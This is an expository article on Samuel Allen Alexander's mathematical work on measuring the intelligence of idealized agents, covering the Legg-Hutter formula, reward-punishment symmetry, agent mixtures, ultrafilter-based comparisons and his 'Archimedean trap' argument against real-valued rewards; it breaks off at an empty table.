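# Samuel Allen Alexander on measuring universal intelligence and on "Reward is Enough"

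## Alexander's starting points: machines that know things and the Legg-Hutter measure

Samuel Allen Alexander is a mathematical logician who studies how to measure the intelligence of idealized agents. These are mathematical objects, such as a rule for choosing actions or a set of statements that a machine can derive, with no limits on time or memory. Much of his work starts from a formula that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. The formula scores an agent by its expected reward across all suitable computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Alexander has asked whether such scores can be negative, whether real numbers are a fine enough scale for rewards and intelligence, and what happens when agents reason about or design other agents. His work on agent design includes a reply to "Reward is Enough", a paper from the AI company DeepMind.

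Alexander received a doctorate in mathematics from Ohio State University in 2013, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers that lists 41 publications by him. The early ones are mostly about logic, including paradoxes of knowledge and notations for very large ordinal numbers. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), published in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, lists him as a quantitative research analyst at the New York office of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A 2021 paper gives the same affiliation. His PhilPeople profile lists his location as New York but no current employer. PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, lists further work in the same journal and at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), some of it written with Hutter. His most recent work appears to be a talk with Arthur Paul Pedersen, *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence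 calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* (2024).

### A machine that knows its own code

Before he wrote about agents that act, Alexander wrote about agents that only know things. Logicians identify a knowing agent with the set of statements it knows, and they assume that if it knows A and knows that A implies B, it also knows B. The agent is mechanical if some Turing machine, an idealized computer running one fixed program, could list everything the agent knows, and that program is the agent's code.

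In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) adds one symbol, K, to the language of arithmetic, so that Kφ means "the agent knows φ". Everything his agents know is true (Kφ → φ), a property logicians call factivity. An agent can be factive without knowing that it is, because that knowledge is a separate condition, K(Kφ → φ).

A mechanical agent cannot know both its own code and its own factivity, meaning that everything it knows is true. The argument resembles the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose the agent knows its own factivity and knows that its code is program m, and take a sentence G that amounts to "program m never lists G". The agent can reason that if it knew G, program m would list G, so G would be false. Since everything it knows is true, it can conclude that it does not know G, and so program m never lists G. That conclusion is G itself, so the agent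 has proved G and therefore knows it, which is a contradiction.

The logician William Reinhardt distinguished two ways of stating that an agent is a machine. Let W_e be the set of numbers that the e-th Turing machine lists, and let φ be a statement about a number x.

- "I know which machine I am": ∃e K∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e)
- "I know that I am some machine": K∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e)

Only the position of the K differs, much as knowing who stole a car differs from knowing that somebody did. Reinhardt proved that an agent which knows its own factivity cannot know which machine it is. He conjectured that such an agent can still know that it is some machine, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. Alexander's theorem covers the opposite case. His agent knows exactly which machine it is and therefore cannot know its own factivity, although it is truthful.

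For each number n, Alexander writes down a theory that contains arithmetic, the usual assumptions about knowledge apart from factivity, and the claim that the agent's knowledge is exactly what machine n lists. It also contains the claim that the agent knows each of these things. A computer can turn n into the number of a machine that lists every consequence of the theory. For most n, this list differs from machine n's, so the claim about the agent's code is false. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, the two lists agree for some n. Alexander takes the agent that knows exactly the consequences of the theory for that n. Every axiom is then true of the agent, so everything it knows is true. The Gödel-style argument fails at its second step because "Whatever I know is true" is not among the axioms.

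Carlson's result was much harder to prove. In an earlier preprint, *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), Alexander attributes this to the fact that Carlson's machines know their own truthfulness, which forced Carlson to analyze ordinal arithmetic carefully. Both theorems concern agents that draw every consequence of what they know and that recognize a given program as the source of all their knowledge, so they don't rule out an ordinary program storing a copy of its source code.

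### Measuring a knowing agent with ordinals

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander assigns such agents intelligence levels that are ordinal numbers. Ordinals continue past the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on to ω, the first infinite ordinal, then to ω+1, ω+2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and far beyond.

Computer programs can name many ordinals. The program "End" prints nothing and stands for 0. A program that prints "End" stands for 1, a program that prints that program stands for 2, and a program that loops forever, printing each program in this sequence in turn, stands for ω. In general, a program is a code for an ordinal if everything it prints is also a code for an ordinal, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ones whose codes it prints. The ordinals that have codes are the computable ordinals.

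Alexander defines an agent's level as the least ordinal greater than every computable ordinal that has a code the agent knows to be a code. If an agent recognizes codes for 0, 1 and 2 and nothing else, its level is 3. If it recognizes a code for every finite number but does not know that the endless loop is also a code, its level is ω. Learning this raises its level to ω+1. The level always exists and is a computable ordinal, because the agent is mechanical, so a program can list the codes it recognizes, and truthful, so all of them are genuine. No program can list codes for all the computable ordinals and nothing else, so no such agent can recognize codes for all of them.

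Alexander proves all of that, but he only argues that the level has something to do with intelligence. Each time a scheme for naming ordinals runs out, going further takes pattern-matching, creativity and generalization, and he conjectures informally that each such leap needs strictly more intelligence than the ones before. He compares the measure to an IQ score, which psychologists use even though intelligence is probably not one-dimensional, and he notes that some very intelligent people do not know what an ordinal is. One of his examples points to a further weakness. An agent may accept a code for ε₀, an ordinal far above ω², because it trusts a mathematics professor who vouched for it. The agent's level then rises above ε₀ even though the agent invented nothing.

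### Reinforcement learning and the Legg-Hutter formula

A knowing agent takes no actions; Alexander likens it to a system left in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure what an agent does. They informally define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they make this precise with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. Formally, the agent and the environment are both functions of the history so far. The agent gives a probability for each possible next action, and the environment gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

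One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. Each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, and "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. Over endless rounds the total reward would grow without limit, so Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The game would meet this limit if the reward for a correct guess started at ½ and halved every round. The expected total reward would then be ½ for an agent that always guesses "one" and ¼ for an agent that always guesses "two".

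No single game will do as an intelligence test. Alexander proves this for the case without randomness: take any agent, record the actions it takes in a given environment, and build a second agent that repeats them blindly. The copy ignores everything it is shown and earns exactly the same reward. A sensible measure therefore has to draw on many environments, and Legg and Hutter's draws on infinitely many:

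Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every computable environment that meets the limit on total reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The programming language is a universal Turing machine (UTM), an idealized computer that can run any program.
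- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally and still give a finite sum. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that an intelligent agent follows the razor, so a test should on average reward agents that do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the definition.

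The choice of weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, a Generalist that learns simple patterns and a Specialist that is superb at chess and little else. The numbers are invented.

| Environment | Generalist's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward | Program length, UTM 1 | Program length, UTM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
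| Always press the same button | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Alternate between two buttons | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Win at chess | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 bits | 1 bit |

On UTM 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The Generalist scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.003, about 0.33, and the Specialist 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.031, about 0.11. UTM 2 has chess as a built-in command, and its weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/2. On UTM 2 the Generalist scores about 0.13 and the Specialist about 0.52, even though neither agent has changed its behavior.

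Legg and Hutter have something like UTM 1 in mind when they give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, because chess takes a fairly long program and Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is at the top of their scale. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

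Nobody can compute Υ exactly. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for μ, but it cannot in general prove that the last one found is the shortest, because some of the remaining shorter programs may run forever and no general method can tell which ones will. Legg and Hutter accept this and present Υ as a definition, leaving practical tests to approximations such as running an agent on a random sample of environments. The problem matters little for Alexander's purposes, since he proves theorems about the scores and seldom needs their values.

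### Dependence on the universal Turing machine

The reversal in the toy example is harder to dismiss. Switching UTMs changes Kolmogorov complexity by a limited amount, because one UTM can run another's programs through an interpreter, which adds at most a fixed number of bits. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit interpreter allows weights to shift by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that a new UTM can change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the UTMs are simple.

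Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly the measure can behave without that restriction. They used a slightly different version, in which scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose AIXI is built on one UTM, and an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever if it is any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the rest, every computable environment still has some weight, so the weighting is legitimate. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

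Leike and Hutter also proved a converse, that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some UTM. Their proof uses a "dogmatic" weighting, dominated by an environment that gives zero reward forever to any agent that departs from the chosen behavior. The UTM behind this weighting need not differ much from an ordinary one. They estimated that a rigged UTM with a tolerance of 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary UTM's programs. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

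Leike and Hutter also called their rigged UTMs unnatural, and an objector could hope to rule such machines out. That would require a criterion for a natural UTM, and they knew of none that worked. One could insist that a UTM have short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but then the criterion depends on the choice of reference machine.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, are less troubled by sensitivity to the UTM. They write that it "could be considered a feature" because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can pick a UTM on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs, as UTM 2 does in the toy example. This reply works for a user who already knows which kind of intelligence matters, but it means giving up on one ranking that holds for everybody. It also does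 not explain what kind of intelligence an agent has when it does nothing and some UTM places it near the top. Alexander and Hutter do propose limiting the choice to UTMs that treat rewards and punishments alike, a condition that matters once environments can give negative rewards.

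## Negative intelligence and mixtures of agents

In the original Legg-Hutter measure, rewards are never negative, so scores can't be either. Alexander and Hutter let rewards range from −1 to 1, so environments can punish agents, and they argue that negative scores then make sense. If intelligence is the ability to collect large rewards on average across many environments, an agent that mostly collects punishments has negative intelligence.

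Punishments make total reward harder to define. An environment that alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 forever has no total reward, because the running total never converges. Alexander and Hutter therefore consider only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1.

### Swapping rewards and punishments

The dual of an agent behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Write s̄ for the history s with the sign of every reward flipped. The dual agent π̄ and the dual environment μ̄ are then:

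- π̄(a | s) = π(a | s̄): the dual agent flips the history and does what π would do.
- μ̄(o, r | s) = μ(o, −r | s̄): the dual environment flips the history, consults μ, and flips the reward that μ gives.

The dual agent in the dual environment earns the negative of the original agent's total in the original environment, V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ). If μ opens with a reward of 0.3 with some probability, μ̄ opens with −0.3 with the same probability. The dual agent flips the −0.3 back to 0.3 and chooses its action as π would. The same happens in every round, so each history of π in μ has an equally probable mirror image with the opposite total. Since the dual of a dual is the original, V(π̄, μ) = −V(π, μ̄) also holds.

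Subtracting 1 from every reward would also turn rewards into punishments. But an environment that gives no reward would then give −1 in every round, and its total would fall without limit. Subtraction also makes no difference to a fully informed agent unless the agent can quit. Alexander and Hutter note that a player should stay at a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars but leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. Subtraction also changes AIXI's behavior, because AIXI's predictions leave some probability unassigned, which can be read as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and explore reading the missing probability as ignorance instead.

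### Symmetric machines and the score of zero

For the mirror image to extend from single environments to the whole measure, an environment and its dual need equal weight. Alexander and Hutter call a UTM symmetric if K(μ) = K(μ̄) for every computable environment, and show how to build one from an ordinary UTM. Every program in the new language starts with one extra bit, which they write as the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as before. After NEG, it flips the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program on the result, and flips the rewards in the output. So if POS followed by some code produces μ, NEG followed by the same code produces μ̄, and the two programs are equally long. The only technical requirement is that histories be encoded so that the machine can detect where the code ends and the history begins.

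On a symmetric UTM the score of the dual agent follows in three steps:

Υ(π̄) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π̄, μ) = −Σ 2^(−K(μ̄)) V(π, μ̄) = −Υ(π)

The middle step uses the mirror-image result and the equal weights. The last step works because the dual of an admissible environment is also admissible, so the sum over duals covers the same environments in a different order. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

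A small example shows the cancellation. In a two-round environment, action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and action 0 gives 0. Its dual is the same except that action 1 gives −0.5. Each environment has a weight of 1/8, and the scores below leave out all others. The learner starts with action 1, repeats it after a positive reward and switches to action 0 after a negative one.

| Agent | Total in the environment | Total in its dual | Score |
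| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 | (1 − 0.5)/8 = 0.0625 |
| Dual of the learner | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | (0.5 − 1)/8 = −0.0625 |
| Always action 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | 0 |

The blind agent that always takes action 1 does as well as the learner in the first environment, but only by luck, and it loses the same amount in the dual. The gain and loss cancel only because the two environments have equal weights. If the dual needed one more bit, its weight would be 1/16, and the blind agent would score 1/8 − 1/16 = 0.0625, as much as the learner scores on the symmetric machine.

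Legg had already used the extra bit in a practical test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) drew random programs in a very small programming language and tested agents in the environments they produced. The first bit of each program determined whether the rewards were negated, so that an agent acting at random should score zero, and in their runs it did. With episodes of 100,000 steps, the learning agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected, from one that only tracks the average reward of each action up to an approximation of AIXI. These runs suggest that zero is a workable baseline, although they used only one simple language and minor variations of it.

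### What the zero score leaves out

Leike and Hutter asked what properties a good UTM should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. Symmetry rules out one of the worst cases Leike and Hutter found. An agent that does nothing ignores rewards, so no symmetric UTM can rank it near the top.

Rigging is still possible, though. For example, an environment could give a first reward of 0.01, then a reward of 0.9 for pressing button A or −0.9 for pressing button B. One can choose a UTM that gives this environment nearly all the weight. After the POS and NEG construction, which works on rigged UTMs as well as ordinary ones, the environment and its dual share nearly all the weight. An agent that presses A after a positive first reward and B after a negative one, and ignores all later rewards, scores close to the maximum.

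The theorem also implies, oddly, that an agent that plays perfect chess from the position on the board but never reads its rewards scores exactly 0 on any symmetric UTM. For every environment that rewards checkmate, an equally weighted one punishes it, and the agent delivers checkmate in both. A mediocre player that checks whether winning is rewarded could therefore score higher. This example is an inference from the theorem and does not come from Alexander and Hutter. They suggest measuring chess intelligence with a UTM on which chess environments have short programs, but that would not help if the UTM is symmetric.

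Alexander and Hutter defend symmetry on the grounds that the sign of a reward is a convention. In a parallel universe, researchers might have written rewards as negative numbers and punishments as positive ones, and a program that defines an environment should specify which convention it uses. That is a good reason for a language to treat the two conventions alike, but a weaker one for giving tasks that punish checkmate as much weight as tasks that reward it. Someone who wants to measure skill at chess has no reason to weight them equally. The zero makes sense if intelligence means finding out from rewards what the goal is and then pursuing it, but it makes much less sense as a measure of competence at a known goal.

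### Absolute values and the sign of a score

A reward minimizer needs as much skill as a reward maximizer. Leike and Hutter made this point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where the agent with the lowest score is AIXI's "twin sister", which minimizes expected reward. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to somebody who gets every question wrong on a true-false IQ test. Getting them all wrong is as hard as getting them all right, so one might assume that the person did it on purpose. On this view, the absolute value |Υ(π)| is the better measure, and it gives both the learner and its dual 0.0625. Alexander and Hutter note that this would fit better with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

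They consider both measures valid, with Υ measuring performance and |Υ| measuring how consistently an agent pushes rewards to one extreme or the other. An agent that flips a coin at the start to decide whether to act as the learner or as its dual scores 0 on both measures because it isn't consistent across runs, although it plays skillfully in each one.

If somebody knew that an agent's score was negative, they could get good behavior out of it by flipping its rewards. Alexander and Hutter therefore ask whether a program could work out the sign of Υ(π) from a description of π. On some asymmetric UTMs this is trivial, because a very simple environment that gives everybody a total reward of 1 can make every score positive. On at least one symmetric UTM it is impossible. Their proof gives most of the weight to the following environment and its dual:

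1. The environment pays 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter the code of some program T.
2. If the agent enters one, the environment charges 0.51 and starts running T.
3. If T ever halts, the environment pays 1.

Suppose an agent enters the code of T after a positive first reward and nothing after a negative one. In the environment, it gets a total of 0.5 if T halts and −0.5 if T runs forever. In the dual, it gets −0.01. The sum is 0.49 if T halts and −0.51 if it doesn't, so computing the sign of the agent's score would decide whether T halts, which no program can do for every T. Alexander and Hutter left open whether there is a symmetric UTM on which the sign is computable, even by a program that may fail when the score is exactly 0.

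### Mixing agents by lottery

The agent that flips a coin at the start raises a technical problem, because agents in this theory are functions from histories to probabilities and have nowhere to store the result. A real program can store it and act on it for the rest of the run. Some programs have no counterpart in the theory at all, such as one that checks the clock and acts as one agent in the morning and another in the afternoon.

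Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, show that the lottery does have a counterpart. They took the idea from sortition, the practice of filling public offices by lot. Suppose the lottery picks agent i with probability wᵢ. The mixture agent chooses action a after history h with probability

Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(ha) / Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(h)

Here Pᵢ(h) is the product of the probabilities with which agent i would have chosen the actions in h, and ha is h followed by a. The formula uses Bayes' rule to infer which agent is acting. It updates each agent's weight by how likely that agent would have been to choose the actions so far, then uses the updated weights to average the agents' probabilities for the next action.

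If two equally weighted agents choose action 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.5 in every round, their mixture first chooses 0 with probability 0.70. If it chooses 0, the first agent's weight rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and the probability of another 0 rises to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.757. The probability of two 0s in a row is therefore 0.70 × 0.757 = 0.53, which is the average of the two agents' separate probabilities, 0.81 and 0.25. An agent that chose 0 with probability 0.70 in every round would choose two 0s in a row with probability 0.49, so it would not match the lottery.

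The same averaging holds for every sequence of actions, so in any environment where the original agents have expected total rewards, the mixture's expected total is the weighted average of theirs. Its score is also the weighted average of their scores under any measure that, like Legg and Hutter's, adds up expected rewards with fixed nonnegative weights. Alexander and colleagues present this as a way to combine agents without surprises, since the agents' weaknesses cannot compound. The agents' strengths cannot compound either. If the Generalist and the Specialist from the earlier toy example score 0.33 and 0.11, an even mixture scores 0.22, which is worse than using the Generalist alone. The theorem doesn't cover teams whose members exchange information, or a system that recognizes a chessboard and hands the game to the Specialist.

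Recent papers on universal agents differ on whether an agent should learn from its own actions. Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) also mixes over programs that generate behavior, but treats the agent's own actions as choices that carry no evidence. Under that rule, the probability in the example would stay at 0.70 after the first action. The two rules serve different purposes, because Ortega's weights represent beliefs about how the world responds, and an agent should not learn about the world from its own choices. A mixture agent's weights are only the probabilities that the lottery picked each agent, and actions are good evidence of which one it picked.

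Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further in the opposite direction from Ortega. Their agents predict their own actions and treat them as evidence about the rest of the world, so an agent playing against a copy of itself can take its own cooperation as a sign that the copy will cooperate. Hutter co-wrote the paper, but it does not cite Alexander's work.

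### Three theorems that follow from averaging

Alexander and colleagues use mixtures to prove that two symmetry conditions on intelligence measures are equivalent. An agent is self-dual if it equals its own dual. Agents that ignore rewards are self-dual, and so are some that react to the size of a reward but not to its sign. A measure is weakly symmetric if all self-dual agents score 0, and strongly symmetric if Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π) for every agent π, where π̄ is the dual of π. An even mixture of any agent and its dual is self-dual, so under weak symmetry it scores 0. Its score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so one must be the negative of the other. Alexander and Hutter had given an informal version of this argument in 2021, using a coin flip.

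Anyone who thinks that self-dual agents should score 0 must therefore accept that the dual of every agent scoring above 0 has negative intelligence. However, the proof requires all self-dual agents to score 0. Someone who accepts a score of 0 only for agents that ignore rewards can still reject the conclusion, because the mixture of an agent and its dual usually reacts to rewards.

Call a set of agents separable if some environment gives every member more reward than every other agent, or gives every member less. By the next theorem, a separable set and its complement must both be closed under mixtures, meaning that a mixture of members is always a member. For example, the set of agents that choose their first move by a fair coin flip is not separable. The agent that always starts with 0 and the agent that always starts with 1 are both outside this set, but their even mixture is in it and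 gets exactly the average of their rewards, because environments respond only to an agent's actions, not to the probabilities behind them.

Conversely, if both sets are closed under mixtures, the set is separable provided that some environment never gives a member and a non-member the same expected reward. The theorem is most useful for showing that an incentive scheme is impossible. It gives no method for designing one that works, and it does not cover schemes that favor the right agents only most of the time.

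The third theorem is that strict local maxima and minima of intelligence are deterministic. A strict local maximum is an agent that scores higher than every other agent whose action probabilities are all close to its own, ignoring differences in situations that the agent never reaches. An agent that sometimes chooses at random between two actions has the same score as an even mixture of two copies of itself, one leaning slightly toward the first action and the other equally far toward the second. It therefore cannot score higher than both copies.

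Alexander and colleagues conclude that designers gain nothing by giving agents genuine random number generators, such as expensive ones based on quantum mechanics. For a fixed measure, this is right about any single decision, because at least one of the actions the agent might pick scores as well as the random choice. But the theorem does not show that strict local maxima exist, and a random agent can still tie for the best score.

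Randomness can also help an agent meet a different standard. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, want an agent that eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable value in every environment of a given class. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can do this for margins below 1/4, where values range from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee's agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability, and they prove that with suitable settings it gets within any margin, however small, provided its hypotheses include the truth about its own future rewards. The results are compatible because an agent that fails permanently in a few environments can still do well on a weighted average, but it can't meet Kim and Lee's standard.

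### One environment for a whole measure

The lottery also works for environments. Alexander and colleagues use the same formula to mix infinitely many environments into one, where every agent's expected total reward equals its score on the whole measure. Leike and Hutter had already written Legg-Hutter intelligence as an agent's value in one mixture of all environments, the same kind of mixture that defines AIXI. The 2023 theorem extends this to other choices of weights and to environments that give negative rewards.

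The extension requires the weights to add up to 1, and multiplying them by a constant can ensure this. It also requires the expected running total of rewards to stay between −1 and 1 at every step in every environment that counts. A limit on the final total guarantees this when all rewards are positive or zero, but not when there are punishments. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 five times and then −1 five times has a final total of 0, but its running total reaches 5. The 2021 measure allows such environments, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it.

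A single environment can measure intelligence without contradicting Alexander's proof that a blind copy can match any agent in a single game, because that proof assumed a game without randomness. The mixture environment in effect starts with a random draw that the agent cannot see, and a blind copy that replays the right actions for one draw will usually be wrong for another.

Nobody can build this environment exactly for the Legg-Hutter measure, because the measure's weights are not computable. The test by Legg and Veness roughly approximates it, since each trial draws a random program and lets the agent find out what kind of world it is in.

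## Whether real numbers can measure reward and intelligence

The Legg-Hutter measure gives every agent a real number, whether it is expressed as a sum or as one mixed environment. A simpler approach is to ask which of two agents is more intelligent without scoring either. Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats the comparison as an election in which the environments are the voters.

### An election among environments

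The agents and environments in this election involve no randomness. Each environment on an endless list votes for the agent that collects more total reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment.

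With infinitely many voters, both sides can have infinitely many votes, so Alexander needs a rule for which sets of voters count as majorities. He wants the rule to meet five conditions:

- The empty set is not a majority.
- A majority with extra voters is still a majority.
- For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters is a majority.
- The voters that two majorities have in common are also a majority.
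- No single voter is a majority.

Logicians call a rule that meets the first four conditions an ultrafilter, and a free ultrafilter if it also meets the fifth. The condition about shared voters would be odd in an ordinary election. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, imagine that a Dog party wins one year and a Cat party the next. The voters who switched from Dog to Cat could then decide the third election alone. But the condition keeps comparisons consistent. If one majority ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, the voters in both majorities rank A above C. The condition makes these shared voters a majority too, so A beats C.

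With finitely many voters, no rule meets all five conditions, because the overlaps between majorities shrink to a single voter, who is a dictator. With infinitely many voters, free ultrafilters exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a majority, so an agent could lose in the first trillion environments and still win the election. The Legg-Hutter measure has the opposite bias, and Alexander objects that environments with programs of at most 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments have longer programs.

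The advantage of the election is that Alexander can prove theorems about it. One concerns a team of two agents, A and B, that acts as A if its first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. The theorem would fail if margins counted, as these invented scores show:

| Agent | Score where the first observation is even | Score where it is odd | Total |
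| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A′ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B′ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Team of A and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a majority. If the even ones do, the team of A and B ties with A, whatever B does.

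Another theorem is about agents that quit once they have earned a certain total. If environments never punish and always give 0 to an agent that skips its turn, quitting cannot make an agent more intelligent, because the quitter never ends up with more reward. If environments can punish, a quitter may keep a reward that a more persistent agent later loses. Alexander concludes that the ranking should then depend on how much risk one is willing to accept.

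Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same election to ask whether different versions of RL are equivalent. They compare four versions, all with whole-number rewards, in which agents and environments are each either deterministic or random. Two versions are equivalent only if each can be translated into the other without changing which agent does better. They prove that no two of the four are equivalent. Translation fails because lotteries over agents or environments can produce an endless rising sequence of expected rewards that all stay below another expected reward. Without randomness, every total reward is a whole number, and an endless rising sequence of whole numbers eventually passes any given whole number. Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the result still holds if rewards can be fractions.

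Real numbers meet a similar obstacle in Alexander's work with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In their game, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 in every round, and the predictor wins if from some round on it always matches the evader. Hibbard had measured predictors by how fast the running times of the evaders they defeat can grow. Alexander and Hibbard note that any scale for growth rates gives such a measure. They prove that no real-valued scale for all functions on the natural numbers can both give faster-growing functions higher values and have no upper limit. Given functions with values above 1, 2, 3 and so on, some function outgrows them all, and its value would have to be above every whole number. Ordinals avoid this problem, but any particular ordinal scale that they consider eventually runs out of values. The theorem depends on including all functions, however. Programs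 have only countably many running times, and a suitable real-valued scale exists for those. It uses an endless series of ever faster-growing benchmarks, chosen so that every running time is eventually outgrown by one of them. A running time's score is the position of the first benchmark that outgrows it, plus a fraction that keeps the scores in order of growth.

### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, builds an argument about AI on this kind of obstacle:

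1. Traditional RL uses real numbers as rewards.
2. Real numbers cannot accurately measure a non-Archimedean ordering.
3. In some tasks, the values of the possible results form a non-Archimedean ordering.
4. An AGI could understand and attempt such tasks, even if it did them badly.
5. Therefore, traditional RL will probably not lead to AGI.

An ordering here says which items are significantly less than others. It is Archimedean if every infinite sequence in which each item is significantly greater than the one before eventually gets significantly above any given item. The growth rates of running times are not Archimedean. In the sequence n, n², n³ and so on, each function grows significantly faster than the one before, but none grows faster than 2ⁿ. A real-valued function f measures an ordering accurately if there is a fixed gap r > 0 such that x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x)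 is at least r below f(y).

Premise 2 can be proved by contradiction. Suppose x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on rise by significant steps but never get significantly above y. If f were accurate, each step would add at least r, so f(xₙ) would be at least f(x₀) + nr. For a large enough n, that is at least f(y) + r, so xₙ would be significantly above y, which contradicts the assumption. If r is 1, f(x₀) is 0 and f(y) is 1,000, the contradiction comes at x₁₀₀₁ at the latest.

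For premise 3, Alexander suggests that the beauty of songs may be non-Archimedean, as may the harm done by a robotic surgeon whose mistakes get worse and worse but are never as bad as killing the patient. He accepts that readers may reject these examples, so he also gives a mathematical one. An agent could write down a theory with a proof that it is consistent, and receive a reward for the theory's strength. It could start with the standard axioms of arithmetic, add the statement that these axioms are consistent, then add the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on. Each theory is significantly stronger than the last, and a theory which states that all of them together are consistent is significantly stronger than any of them. The task is contrived, but Alexander replies that so are the programs computer scientists use to prove that the halting problem is unsolvable.

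Alexander also argues that a very large finite reward is no substitute for an infinite one. His example is an environment with two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 on all others. The agent should always press blue, because the next infinite reward is only finitely many presses away and outweighs everything red would give in the meantime.

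With a reward of 1,000,000 instead of an infinite one, blue is better only at first. After the reward on press 524,288 (2¹⁹), the next one takes another 524,288 presses. Red would give a total of 524,288 in that time, so blue is still better. After the reward on press 1,048,576 (2²⁰), the next one takes another 1,048,576 presses, and red would give more than a million in that time. From then on, the agent does better with red, and a larger finite reward would only delay the switch.

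The designer could make blue's rewards grow with the waits. Alexander replies that this encodes the right actions in the rewards by hand, which is possible only because the designer already understands this simple environment completely.

### Alexander's remedies

Alexander proposes two solutions. One is preference-based learning, in which the agent learns which of two actions or sequences of actions is better and receives no numerical rewards. He thinks this avoids the problem. The other is to take rewards from a larger number system.

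| Number system | What it adds | Alexander's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
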